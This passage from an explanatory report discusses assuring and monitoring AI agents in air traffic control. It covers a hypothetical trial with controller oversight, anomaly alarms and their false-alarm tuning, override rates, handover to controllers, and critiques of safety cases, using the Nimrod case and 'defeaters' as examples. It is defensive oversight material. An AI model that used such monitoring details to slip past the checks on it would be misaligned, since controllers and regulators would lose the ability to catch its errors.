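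| EU AI Act | Accuracy and robustness | Human oversight | Logging | Only through future aviation rules |
| CAA guidance on AI | No detailed tests | Explainability and oversight, in general terms | No detailed scheme | No |
| FAA roadmap | No detailed tests | No detailed tests | No detailed scheme | No |

### Watching a system after release

The teaching case gives the fullest picture of how a provider might monitor an agent in service, but the trial it describes is hypothetical, a "plausible near-future scenario". In the scenario, a reinforcement-learning agent has completed Machine Basic Training, yet one of the case's later questions is whether such an agent should take that assessment at all. In reality, the only agents with published grades, Hawk and Falcon, do not use reinforcement learning, and neither passed.

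In the imagined trial, the agent recommends clearances for one London sector. A controller accepts, changes or rejects each one, and only the controller talks to pilots. The developers freeze the neural network before the trial so that it remains the system they tested. A safety officer watches, a computer records every recommendation and response, and an oversight board can stop the trial. Software also checks for traffic unlike anything in the training data and for signs of uncertainty in the network. If either appears, the controller resumes working without the agent.

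Such alarms are hard to tune. If the software checked the traffic at every six-second update and raised a false alarm on one check in 1,000, controllers would get a false alarm every 100 minutes, or about 14 a day, and would soon learn to ignore them. A less sensitive alarm might miss a radar feed failure. Before relying on any alarm, the provider should replay recorded faults and count how many the software detects at a false-alarm rate that controllers will accept.

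One proposed signal is the network's estimate of future reward. A sudden drop could mean that the traffic is getting difficult. The teaching case rightly warns that nobody has shown how this estimate relates to a real safety margin. An agent that has failed to detect a conflict may predict a high reward right up to the loss of separation.

Overrides are more informative but ambiguous. If controllers reject 20% of the recommendations in the first month and 5% in the sixth, they may have become more familiar with the advice, or they may have stopped checking it. The network is frozen, so the advice can't have improved. Putting a few known bad recommendations into simulator sessions every month would help distinguish the two explanations without endangering anyone.

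Monitoring also detects errors late, because a prediction about where an aircraft will be in ten minutes can't be checked for ten minutes. Keane and colleagues accept that live validation of the twin would be a lagging indicator. They propose that the twin should warn agents when traffic leaves the conditions in which its predictions are reliable, so that an agent could hand back control. This is sensible only if a controller is ready to take over. A controller who has been watching passively for two hours may need a minute or more to understand the traffic, and the agent is most likely to hand back control when the traffic is unusual. The handover therefore needs its own evidence, from simulator runs in which the agent hands back control without warning.

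### Confirmation and independent challenge

The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She preferred that engineers try to show how the system could become unsafe.

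The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

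Defenders reply that this shows a bad safety case, and that the remedy is independent challenge. An explicit argument at least gives critics claims to challenge, which a set of test reports alone doesn't. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed that safety case writers should search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. For claim 8.1.1 in the Bluebird case, a defeater might be that the real descents used for comparison exclude aircraft under speed restrictions. The team would then have to test descents under speed restrictions or narrow the claim.

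This is a good reply, but its strength depends on who challenges the case. The Bluebird case comes from people who also helped to build the digital twin. They planned a workshop for March 2026 with regulators, government bodies and experts in validating digital twins, which should help to find missing claims, but workshop participants mostly see the evidence the organisers bring. An outside team would test the case harder if it had the twin, a month of unseen traffic and a budget for finding flights that the predictor gets badly wrong.

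Independence does not guarantee a careful review either. The Nimrod project's independent adviser was the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the safety case without properly reading the reports behind it. A regulator could make this less likely by requiring reviewers to rerun some of the tests themselves, including a few that the developers did not choose.
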